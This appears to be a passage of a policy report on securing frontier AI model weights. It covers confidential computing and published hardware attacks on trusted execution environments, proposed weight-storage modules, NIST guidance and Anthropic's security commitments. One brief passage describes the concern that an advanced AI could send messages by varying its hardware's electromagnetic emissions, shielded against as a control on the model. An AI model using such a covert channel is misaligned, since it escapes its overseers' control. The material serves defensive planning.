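All of these designs depend on a chain of steps that starts in the factory. The chipmaker gives each chip a secret key, for instance by burning it into tiny fuses, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key and a first piece of start-up code that nobody can change form the chip's root of trust. The developer has to trust the chip's design, the factory and the chipmaker's control over its certificates. Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone who could alter the chip during manufacture could add a backdoor that bypasses every later protection.

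The next step is measured start-up, in which the chip calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip stores these hashes where later software cannot rewrite them. The developer has to trust the code that calculates the hashes. A hash also only identifies software, so a program with a serious flaw still has a valid one.

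The chip then has to prove its state to the developer, a step called attestation. The developer's key server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old reply. The key server checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. The developer can calculate the expected values in advance, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, cites an open-source tool for this. Attestation gives no protection if anyone else has the chip's signing key, because they could forge the reply.

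If the checks succeed, the key server encrypts the key that decrypts the weights so that only the environment it has just checked can recover it. The server then sends the encrypted key through the host, which cannot read it. The developer has to trust the key server completely, because whoever controls it can approve their own machine to receive the key.

The encrypted weights now travel through the host to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own memory. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the accelerator must block the host's access to that memory before decrypting anything and may restore access only after encrypting the results. A 1 TB model needs at least five accelerators with 200 GB of memory each, so they must also verify each other's identity and encrypt the data they exchange. At this step the developer relies on the accelerator's circuits and its firmware,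 the low-level software that controls the chip.

Finally, the approved code runs the model and sends out an encrypted response. Since this code works with the readable weights, the developer has to trust it not to output them.

### Which unknown flaws it contains

| Where the unknown flaw is | Does the environment still protect the weights? |
|---|---|
| The host's operating system or hypervisor | Yes, although an intruder can still shut the service down |
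| The key server | No, because an intruder can send the key to another machine |
| The approved code, including the serving engine | No, because this code can read the weights |
| The chip's firmware | No, because the firmware enforces the other protections |
| The protection of the chip's signing key | No, because an intruder with the key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one |

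The first row is the main reason to use confidential computing. Host software is large and changes often, and with confidential computing a single hypervisor flaw would no longer be enough to read the weights.

Confidential computing gives less protection against attacks through the serving engine. The engine has to accept customers' requests, so an attacker with a suitable exploit might get in through the public service and run code inside the protected environment. Attestation would probably not reveal this, because the engine was the approved program when it started. Confidential computing raises the number of zero-days needed to attack through the hypervisor from one to at least two, but an attack through the engine may still need only one, so the developer still needs an output cap.

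The environment can also hide an intruder from the developer's own staff. Gekker and colleagues list two related obstacles to adoption: a lack of monitoring tools that work inside the protected boundary, and uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without looking inside it.

In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the firmware that controls a processor's inner workings. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could use it to load malicious microcode beneath AMD's protected environments.

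### RAND's conditions for using it on weights

Confidential computing can serve many purposes, and a product that protects a customer's data from a cloud provider does not necessarily keep a model's weights from leaking. RAND therefore sets conditions for using it at SL4:

- The environment must include protection against physical attacks, which GPU versions lacked in 2024.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the environment and exist nowhere else.
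- The environment may run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. This code may output the model's response, but not the weights, the key or anything else.

The condition on keys is stricter than the usual arrangement, in which a key server keeps a copy of the key. Read literally, it requires every environment to have its own key and its own encrypted copy of the weights. A copy stolen from one server's storage would be useless on any other machine. But the developer would need an already approved environment to re-encrypt the weights for each new server, which would make it harder to add capacity quickly.

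The condition on code probably takes the most work to meet. A signature proves that the developer approved a program, but the program may still have flaws, so the protection depends on how well the code was audited. A small program that only runs one model is much easier to audit than a general-purpose serving engine with hundreds of features.

At SL5, RAND adds that the time a computation takes must not depend on the values of the weights. Otherwise, someone who measured response times precisely enough might learn something about the weights.

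### Attacks on server memory

Intel and AMD sell processors with trusted execution environments. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt the server's main memory so that someone who taps it should see only scrambled data.

In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. In the first, WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University passively recorded encrypted data on servers with DDR4 memory and worked out some of the contents. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use WireTap to obtain SGX attestation keys.

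With Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. According to KU Leuven, their device cost less than €50 and required only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

The third attack, TEE.fail, extended the method to the DDR5 memory in newer servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The researchers extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that these keys also compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, because an attacker can run AI workloads without its protections. The interposer tapped the server's main memory, not the GPU's, so the danger to weights comes mainly from forged attestation.

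*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. Under a given key, the processors' encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's earlier version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write. The researchers behind Battering RAM confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates could not fix the flaw in the server processors, so correcting it would require new hardware.

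Neither AMD nor Intel accepted that its product had failed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged the position the company took on Battering RAM, when it pointed to an additional memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically.

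Resistance to physical attack is the first of RAND's conditions, so buying these processors is not enough for a developer to meet the SL4 benchmark.

The risk from these attacks depends on who has physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are more resistant, because an attacker needs an insider, a break-in or a chance to tamper with the machine before delivery. The risk is much greater when a developer runs its model on a customer's premises, because the hardware's owner has unlimited time alone with it. Yet Gekker and colleagues count this kind of deployment among the benefits of confidential computing, since a company could keep control of its weights on hardware it does not own.

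Even if the developer's building is well guarded, an attacker could buy a server of the same type as the developer's, extract its attestation keys in private and use them to make an unprotected machine look genuine. A key server that accepted any genuine chip might then send that machine the key to the weights. The developer should therefore accept only chips that it has registered itself and whose location it knows. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that the organisation operating a machine should have to endorse it.

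### Attacks through software

A developer that assumes an intruder is already on its host has more to fear from software attacks than from physical ones, which have had more publicity. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with that secret could make a machine with old, vulnerable firmware appear up to date. Patching would not restore trust in a chip whose secret had already leaked.

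Other researchers have broken SEV-SNP in several ways. The Heckler and WeSee attacks use malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and deal with something else. StackWarp manipulates the part of the processor that keeps track of a program's working memory, and Fabricked misconfigures the connections within the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPU technology, cites several flaws in Intel's TDX.

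At least one research attack has targeted model weights specifically. HyperTheft, from 2024 according to Unmitigated Risk, extracted them by exploiting patterns in encrypted memory.

So confidential computing protects the weights from a compromised host only if the attacker can't also exploit flaws like these. It still helps, because the attacker needs an additional exploit, and processor flaws are generally harder to find than flaws in ordinary software. But an intelligence service with a large stock of zero-days may well have one for the processor. The steady stream of published attacks is a good reason to count confidential computing as only one layer of defence.

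### NVIDIA's chips and the SL5 draft

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that NVIDIA's confidential computing inherits and extends the threat assumptions of the Intel or AMD technology in the same server. A protected virtual machine on the main processor holds all sensitive code and data before passing them to the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's environment can therefore expose the weights even if NVIDIA's chip has no flaws.

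The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that protect themselves. Thiergart and colleagues compared its requirements with NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and with commercial practice more broadly, and found these gaps:

| What the SL5 draft requires | What was available in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host can reach | On Blackwell, this depends on the main processor's trusted execution environment |
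| The accelerator checks the signature on all code before running it | On Blackwell, this also depends on the main processor's environment |
| Tamper protection covers the accelerator's computing cores and memory | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
| Nobody can combine approved operations to extract data | Current products have no mechanism for this |

The last requirement addresses attacks built from legitimate operations. An accelerator runs a model as a long sequence of small operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or copying a result. Even if each operation is harmless and correctly signed, a compromised host that can choose their order might combine them into a program that moves the weights somewhere the host can read them.

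One solution is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also spares the developer from having to trust the main processor. Another solution is to merge the small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, individually or together. A developer could do this without the chipmaker's help, but its software would become more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either approach is practical for training and for research into a model's internal workings, where the sequence of operations changes constantly.

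Closing the other gaps depends largely on chipmakers. New security features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to influence chip designs long before it places an order. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available by then.

The draft asks developers to test a sample of the chips when they arrive, checking that the host cannot reach protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can reveal a feature that does not work as advertised, but they are much less likely to reveal a flaw that only an attacker knows about or a backdoor in a chip outside the sample.

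### Devices that can run a model but not output it

Ordinary accelerators can run almost any program, including one that copies the weights, so some researchers propose a device with no function for copying them. The proposal is based on the hardware security module (HSM), which uses secret keys without revealing them.

RAND suggests a hardware security module (HSM) for machine learning as one of two ways to store weights at SL5. The weights themselves, not just the keys that decrypt them, would exist only inside the device. Its hardware would block every operation except inference and fine-tuning. RAND expects every production system to use such devices, including those that run on a customer's premises. If training inside them proved impossible, the developer would train the model on a completely isolated network and load the weights there. The modules would then be the only storage devices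 that could leave that network.

RAND considers this approach far more robust than its other recommendations. No person or group could access the weights except through a few predetermined functions, and staff would have fewer settings to get wrong.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues develop a similar idea called a secure weight module. The specialists they consulted ranked it eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and its processor would carry out only the operations that inference needs. It would store the weights in a part of memory that it could write to only once, and keep inputs, intermediate results and outputs in another part. Fixed connections between the two would prevent weights from reaching the output, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything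 unexpected.

The main advantage of a single module is simplicity. Even the best conventional environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. If there are 30 such components and an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of holding an exploit for each, the attacker has a 26 per cent chance of holding at least one. A single module would be safer if the chance of the attacker holding an exploit for it were below 26 per cent, which seems achievable for a simple device whose critical parts engineers can verify mathematically. But every server would contain the same module, and a flaw in its circuits might have no patch.

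Both designs also need an enclosure that resists physical attack. RAND calls for one that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but this must be a mistake, because FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, has only four levels. RAND may have meant Level 4, the strictest. Even that might not be enough, since RAND also recommends asking national security agencies for guidance, and Gekker and colleagues note that the standard's designers did not explicitly consider attacks by states. Gekker's team wants the enclosure to detect intrusion, erase its secrets in response, and withstand attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic signals.

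Many other questions remain open. A large model would not fit into one device, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without giving an attacker a way in. The developer also needs a safe way to copy weights into new modules when demand rises. A customer who could choose exactly what the model learns during fine-tuning might use the process to extract its weights. RAND wants strict limits on these choices but leaves open how much flexibility is safe.

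Specialised hardware also becomes outdated quickly. Developers release new models every few months, and a module that can store only one set of weights would need replacing each time unless the developer could completely erase and reload it. A chip built for current model designs might not run later ones. Updating the firmware is also awkward because it changes the measurements that attestation relies on.

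The most fundamental problem is that a useful model has to answer questions, which leaves it open to distillation and model extraction. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens instead of full probabilities, withholding the model's written reasoning, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. Decades of cryptographic research support the claim that an ordinary hardware security module (HSM) does not leak its keys through its answers, but there is no comparable body of research on AI inference.

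Gekker and colleagues identify slower performance and development time as the drawbacks. They suggest keeping the performance loss below 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a developer would need about 11 per cent more hardware to serve the same customers. That would add about $110 million for every $1 billion it spends on inference chips, not counting the cost of developing the module.

Leading firms have estimated that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. If that work had begun in July 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* appeared, it would end between January 2028 and July 2030. The developer would then have to combine the enclosure with a fast accelerator and an interface that does not leak the weights, so a finished module may well miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

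## Comparison with conventional security for sensitive computation

Companies that hold sensitive data mostly follow the same routine. They list what they have and rank the risks to it, install protections and updates, watch for intruders, respond to the ones they find, and restore normal service. NIST organises its Cybersecurity Framework this way, and its preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the framework to AI systems.

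Conventional security tolerates mistakes because a later step can make up for an earlier one. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a breach that would cost $10 million, and can undo 80 per cent of the damage afterwards. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year. If it could undo none of the damage, its expected loss would be $1 million a year, and it would have to cut the chance of a breach to 2 per cent to get back to $200,000.

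A developer guarding weights cannot undo a theft, and if the attacker uses a flaw nobody else knows about, several of the usual steps help less:

| Step | Why it works for most companies | What it still does for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the risks | Past breaches show how often attacks succeed and what they cost | Produces a list of copies and access routes, but no reliable odds, because there is no record of confirmed thefts |
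| Patch quickly | Most attackers use flaws that already have a patch | Closes known flaws, but not a zero-day |
| Detect intrusions | Tools recognise known attacks and odd behaviour | Catches odd behaviour, if the alarm comes before the copy is complete |
| Respond | Staff isolate machines and close accounts | Can stop a theft in progress, or keep the intruder from coming back for the next model |
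| Recover | Staff restore backups, change passwords and compensate customers | Restores the service, but not the secrecy of the weights |

### Assume breach and zero trust

The idea of designing for intruders who are already inside predates frontier AI. In December 2010, Debora Plunkett, who headed the defensive side of the US National Security Agency, said that there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more" (reported by Fox News). She said the agency had to build its systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in, and that the most sophisticated ones would go unnoticed. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought this "wasn't exactly a revelation", because good security had always had several layers.

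Security engineers now call this rule "assume breach". Its best-known application is zero trust, a way of designing company networks. Older networks had a strong outer boundary and largely trusted anyone inside it, so an intruder who got past the firewall could often move freely. Under zero trust, being inside the network grants no access. Software checks who is making each request, what device they are using and whether they need the resource. Rose, in *Zero Trust Architecture*, attributes the change to remote work, employees' own devices and cloud services, which put much of a company's data outside any boundary it owns.

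Zero trust is useful for protecting weights because an infected office laptop no longer gives an intruder a path to the servers that hold them. Despite the name, the company still has to trust the login system and the software that approves requests, and attackers can target both with zero-days. NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercially available technology. Ordinary companies can therefore adopt zero trust fairly easily, but they also take on whatever unknown flaws those products have. A developer planning for attacks by states has to assume that the software enforcing zero trust has been breached too.

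### NIST's guidance on advanced attackers

NIST's own guidance on advanced attackers, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160 volume 2), goes further. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) wrote it for organisations facing an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and well-resourced adversary who pursues the same target for a long time and adapts to its defences. They assume that such an adversary will get in and stay in, however good the design and components are, because large modern systems always have weaknesses to find. They add that an organisation can rarely be certain it has removed the intruder, who may return anyway. Ron Ross told reporters that the evidence shows "you can't always stop them getting in", according to CyberScoop's *NIST engineering guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems*.

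This is close to RAND's assumption about attackers, but it serves a different goal. Ross and colleagues want an organisation to keep performing its most important functions while under attack. They compare a resilient system to the human body, which fights off most infections and can recover from others. An electricity company meets this goal if it keeps the lights on with an intruder in its network. For an AI developer, continuing to serve customers is not enough, because its most important task is to stop intruders from copying the weights.

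In conventional security, the best available outcome is sometimes to slow the intruder down until the organisation has finished its mission. This idea applies well to model weights, because a limit on outgoing data slows theft and only has to hold until the model is no longer worth stealing.

A second NIST publication, SP 800-172, is more concerned with secrecy. It covers sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers, when that information belongs to a critical programme or a particularly valuable system. Ross and Pillitteri (2025), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, the last public draft of the current version, divide the defence into three parts:

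- an architecture that gives the adversary few chances to get in and stay in
- operations that limit the damage, including damage from intrusions nobody has detected
- the ability to keep working during an attack and recover from it

They recommend balancing measures across the three. For weights, a developer should probably favour the first two, because recovery can't make stolen weights secret again.

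Some of the measures work even if the defender does not know about the flaw. One is the decoy, a component that exists only to attract attackers. A developer could store a file that looks like a model's weights but that no employee has reason to open. Any attempt to read it would raise an alarm, whichever exploit the intruder had used. Another measure is to rebuild machines regularly from a known good copy, which removes software an intruder has hidden there. The intruder can come back with the same zero-day, but risks discovery each time.

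NIST released the final version of SP 800-172 in May 2026. Federal agencies choose which of its requirements to include in their contracts, so it does not oblige an AI developer to apply them to its own models.

### NIST's AI overlay and the SL5 draft

NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls. An overlay adds to and changes the catalogue for a particular purpose. NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI, and the SL5 Task Force also wrote its standard as an overlay. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows clearly what SL5 adds to existing requirements.

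The two projects make very different assumptions. NIST (2026) has published an outline of its first AI overlay, which compares with the SL5 draft as follows:

| | NIST outline, January 2026 | SL5 draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Organisations that use predictive AI, for example to forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants | Developers of frontier models |
| Starting point | Moderate-impact systems with NIST's moderate set of controls | Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's level for cloud systems with information classified up to Secret |
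| Attacks considered | Those in NIST's general catalogue of attacks on machine learning | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Control on preventing exfiltration | Extra explanation | A hardware limit on data leaving the weight enclaves |
| State of the work | An outline with sample controls | A partial draft, covering measures that take years to prepare |

The US government rates a system as moderate-impact if a breach would do serious harm, and high-impact if the harm would be severe or catastrophic. The moderate rating, which may suit software that sorts job applications, is too low for a frontier model whose theft would be permanent and could endanger the public.

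NIST plans a separate volume for AI developers, which would be a fairer comparison with the SL5 draft. But NIST assumes moderate impact in the material for the overview volume, so the assumption would apply to developers too unless NIST changes it. NIST has invited alternatives and says it intends to revisit the assumption. It could start the developers' volume from its high-impact controls instead.

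That volume may not appear soon. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. After an update on 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed the January outline as the newest overlay document. The update mainly announced a change of name, following an executive order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

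In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expect that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". The SL5 draft partly supports this, since nearly all of its requirements use controls from the existing catalogue, but it differs in how strictly developers must apply them. For example, both documents include the control on preventing exfiltration. A company could satisfy it with software that scans outgoing email, but Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that keeps working even if every scanner fails.

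### Four other things that people guard closely

*Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019) contrasts the security of large commercial infrastructure with that of small, high-stakes systems such as nuclear command components, the computers that control very large sums of money, and personal encryption keys. Grosse warns that with the small systems "you don't get a second chance to clean up and try again". Frontier weights have the same problem, but they run on large commercial infrastructure, with thousands of machines and constant changes.

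Four established cases show which parts of this combination are familiar:

| | Size of the secret | Constant availability | People with access | Readable in use | Reversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate keys | Under a kilobyte | No, they can stay offline | A handful, acting together | Only inside a hardware security module (HSM) | Partly, because browser makers can stop trusting a key |
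| Classified networks | From one sentence to many terabytes | Yes, for cleared staff | Often thousands, each with limited access | Yes, on staff's screens | No, though secrets go out of date |
| Payment systems | Keys of a few dozen bytes, and millions of account records | Yes, day and night | A few for the keys, many more for the records | Keys only inside an HSM; records yes | Mostly, through new cards and refunds |
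| Nuclear sites | Kilograms of material, not information | Yes for a running reactor, no for stored material | Hundreds of vetted staff | Not applicable, though staff must handle the material | Sometimes for theft, but not for a release of radiation |
| Frontier weights | Terabytes | Yes for a public service | Dozens or more, including researchers | Yes, inside the accelerators | No |

**Root certificate keys.** A certificate authority is a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Everything it signs depends on a root key, but it uses that key only a few times a year, to approve the other keys it uses for daily signing. The HSM with the root key can stay switched off in a safe the rest of the time, and several people must be present to use it.

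A hardware security module (HSM) can stop an intruder from copying a key, but it will still sign whatever the machine controlling it requests. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, which went bankrupt within weeks of the news. A similar device for model weights would have the same weakness, because an intruder could run the model without copying the weights.

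A developer could imitate the division between root and daily keys by keeping its strongest model offline and serving the public with a weaker one trained on the stronger model's answers. The developer would give up the income from selling access to the stronger model, and the weaker one would still be worth stealing.

The SL5 draft borrows most heavily from classified networks and facilities. Thiergart and colleagues want rooms with an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless safety rules require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Staff would enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Racks that process the most sensitive models would need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is partly a precaution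 against the model itself, since Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced AI might be able to send messages by varying the signals its hardware gives off.

The proposed measures are stricter than the government's standard rules in one respect. The standard rules require specially protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, while the proposed measures would also require them for encrypted traffic from the weight enclaves.

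A private company lacks some of the protections these facilities rely on. It cannot run government background investigations, and only the government and its contractors can get the NSA's highest grade of network encryptor. It may also struggle to vet applicants from abroad, or to monitor staff closely in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance. An outside inspector would be a clear improvement, because a security chief under pressure to open a data centre has a reason to pass it.

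Government networks also leak. A soldier with authorised access copied more than 250,000 diplomatic cables onto discs without needing an exploit. A model's size makes this kind of theft harder, since a 1 TB model would fill about 1,400 CDs, while the cables fit easily on a few.

Like AI companies, banks and card companies have to keep their systems running at all hours, yet they keep their most important keys inside hardware security modules (HSMs). This works because the keys are tiny and the HSM performs a few fixed tasks, such as checking a PIN. A language model's weights are billions of times larger, and the model may use all of them to produce an answer.

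Banks can also recover from many failures. In 2016 hackers used the Bangladesh central bank's own access to the SWIFT messaging network to order transfers of almost $1 billion. Other banks stopped or reversed most of them, and the thieves got away with about $81 million. When someone steals a model, no other institution is in a position to block the transfer.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells nuclear plant operators what attack they must be able to defeat, which it calls the design basis threat. The public version includes several well-trained teams willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the details are secret. The commission also stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. An AI developer that writes its own threat model, by contrast, can choose an adversary it already knows how to stop.

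US rules do not require a nuclear plant operator to defend against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. A private company aiming for SL5, however, would be trying to defend against one. The nuclear precedent supports the view that companies will need government help to reach SL5. It also suggests that a regulator who defined the threat AI developers must defend against would also have to say where their responsibility ends.

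Nuclear engineers design physical defences so that the barriers an intruder has yet to cross when the alarm sounds will hold for longer than the guards take to arrive. A limit on outgoing data restores some of the value of ordinary monitoring in the same way, by delaying the intruder. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each day of noticing an intruder. Copying 1 TB over a fast connection takes under half an hour, so the chance of noticing in time is about 0.02 per cent. If the limit forces even a heavily compressed copy to take seven and a half months, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. This somewhat overstates the gap, since a sudden large transfer is easier to notice than a slow one, but the gap is still very large.

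### Easier and harder than the other cases

The main security advantage of weights over the other secrets is that they are too large to memorise or send in a text message. A developer can also let people use the model without letting them see the weights.

The disadvantages come mostly from how developers work. Makers of payment HSMs rarely change their software, partly because outside laboratories have to test and approve it. The software that runs a large language model may change every few weeks as engineers add models and make it faster, and each change can introduce a flaw or invalidate an earlier review. The system also stays online, which makes this worse because attackers can study and attack it at any hour.

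Weights are also harder to secure than a bank's keys because AI researchers need to experiment on them, which bank staff don't need to do with keys. Researchers often experiment by typing commands and looking at the results. Thiergart and colleagues would ban such interactive programming inside the enclaves, which could make a few minutes' exploration take much longer.

A developer also has to bring in far more outside material, including training data, prompts and code, than a typical classified programme does. Any of it might contain instructions or examples that an attacker planted to corrupt a model. Under the SL5 draft, the developer would hold all of it in a separate area until software had screened it and people had reviewed any suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's screening cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

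### Removing the flaws instead

All of the approaches so far are meant to limit what an attacker can do with software flaws, on the assumption that such flaws will exist. The opposite strategy is to write software without flaws.

A relatively inexpensive way to reduce exploitable flaws is to write software in a memory-safe language. Programs in C and C++, two older languages that operating systems and browsers depend on, can mistakenly read or write memory they should not touch, and attackers turn these errors into exploits. Languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent most of these errors automatically. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 per cent of the serious flaws in major products to memory errors. Google also reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, after it started writing most new code in safer languages.

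In the earlier illustration with 100 products, an attacker with 50 exploits had a 5.9 per cent chance of defeating four independent layers. If the same change removed 70 per cent of those exploits, leaving 15, the chance would fall to about 0.03 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, because a determined attacker would search harder for the remaining flaws.

A memory-safe language does not stop a programmer from checking the wrong permission or trusting the wrong file. Firecracker is written in Rust and runc, the container program, is written in Go, yet Anthropic's models found flaws in both this year. Much of the software that runs large models also depends on C++ and on CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of it for programming GPUs. The Python code on top is memory-safe, but the libraries it calls for heavy computation are not.

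Formal verification, which RAND wants for the most important hardware at SL5, is more ambitious. Engineers can also apply it to software, using a computer to check every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and devices). In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification, which rules out whole classes of common flaws. Later proofs extended this to the compiled program on some processors and showed that a correctly configured seL4 prevents one program from reading another's data.

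Tests on real machines have been encouraging. In a US defence research programme, a team of attackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's mission computer, which ran seL4, and could not break out into the rest of it. RAND recommends this kind of test for an inner layer of defence.

The seL4 proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The processor behaves as its manual describes.
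- The code that starts the kernel is correct, as are small parts in assembly language.
- Devices that can read and write memory directly are either trustworthy or under effective restrictions.
- Attackers do not learn secrets by measuring how long operations take.

Most of these assumptions are harder to justify on a GPU server. The GPU reads and writes memory directly and runs its own firmware, much of which outsiders cannot inspect. Published attacks have repeatedly shown that processors do not always behave as their makers intended. The original proofs also covered a single processor core, while a serving host has dozens. Even a perfect kernel would not protect the weights from a flaw in the serving engine, which has permission to read them.

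Scale is another obstacle. The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new methods. At that rate, a million lines of serving software would need about 2,300 person-years, and engineers would have rewritten much of it before the proof was finished. AI could greatly reduce the labour, and a computer can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI. People would still have to write a correct specification, and chipmakers would have to supply an accurate description of the GPU. NVIDIA has already written some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a language designed for such proofs, so parts of the problem are tractable.

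For now, formal verification suits the small devices around the weights better than the large system that runs the model. A device that counts outgoing data does one simple job and rarely needs new features. If it had 2,000 lines of code, verifying it at seL4's rate would take less than five person-years, which any frontier developer could fund.

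## What developers have committed to and what reviews have found

Each frontier developer largely decides for itself how many of these defences to build. The leading developers have published safety frameworks, in which they list abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise stronger protection for models that have them. How well such a promise protects weights depends on which attackers the company aims to stop and how easily it can change the promise.

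### Anthropic's promise and its revisions

In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Access to the weights would be temporary and would require a hardware device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to leave fake weights on its systems as bait for intruders. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and announced early limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold weights.

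ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. RAND designed SL3 to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic's test for ASL-3 was whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". At first, Anthropic excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days before activating ASL-3, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

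The reasons appear in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic was worried that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also thought the number of employees who could steal a model was too small to affect the risk much. Anthropic may be right about the odds, but nobody can recall stolen weights once a thief has posted them online, whereas a developer can block a jailbreak after finding it.

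A larger change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its 2025 policy would have required protection against theft by states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and will not commit to following the recommendations alone:

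| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of these kinds | At least ASL-3 protections | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
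| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | "Moonshot" security research, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on all developers together, so if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may set the pace. This argument has some merit. If five developers had equally capable models, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 67 per cent. Making one developer's weights impossible to steal would reduce that only to 59 per cent, while halving the risk at all five would reduce it to 41 per cent.

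The argument fails for a developer whose model is clearly better than the rest, because a thief can get that model only from its owner. Anthropic's policy covers this case. The company promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic itself no longer believes it has a significant lead.

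In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgement that the strongest protection against states is not currently possible. RAND was writing about SL5, though, and Anthropic recommends only SL4.

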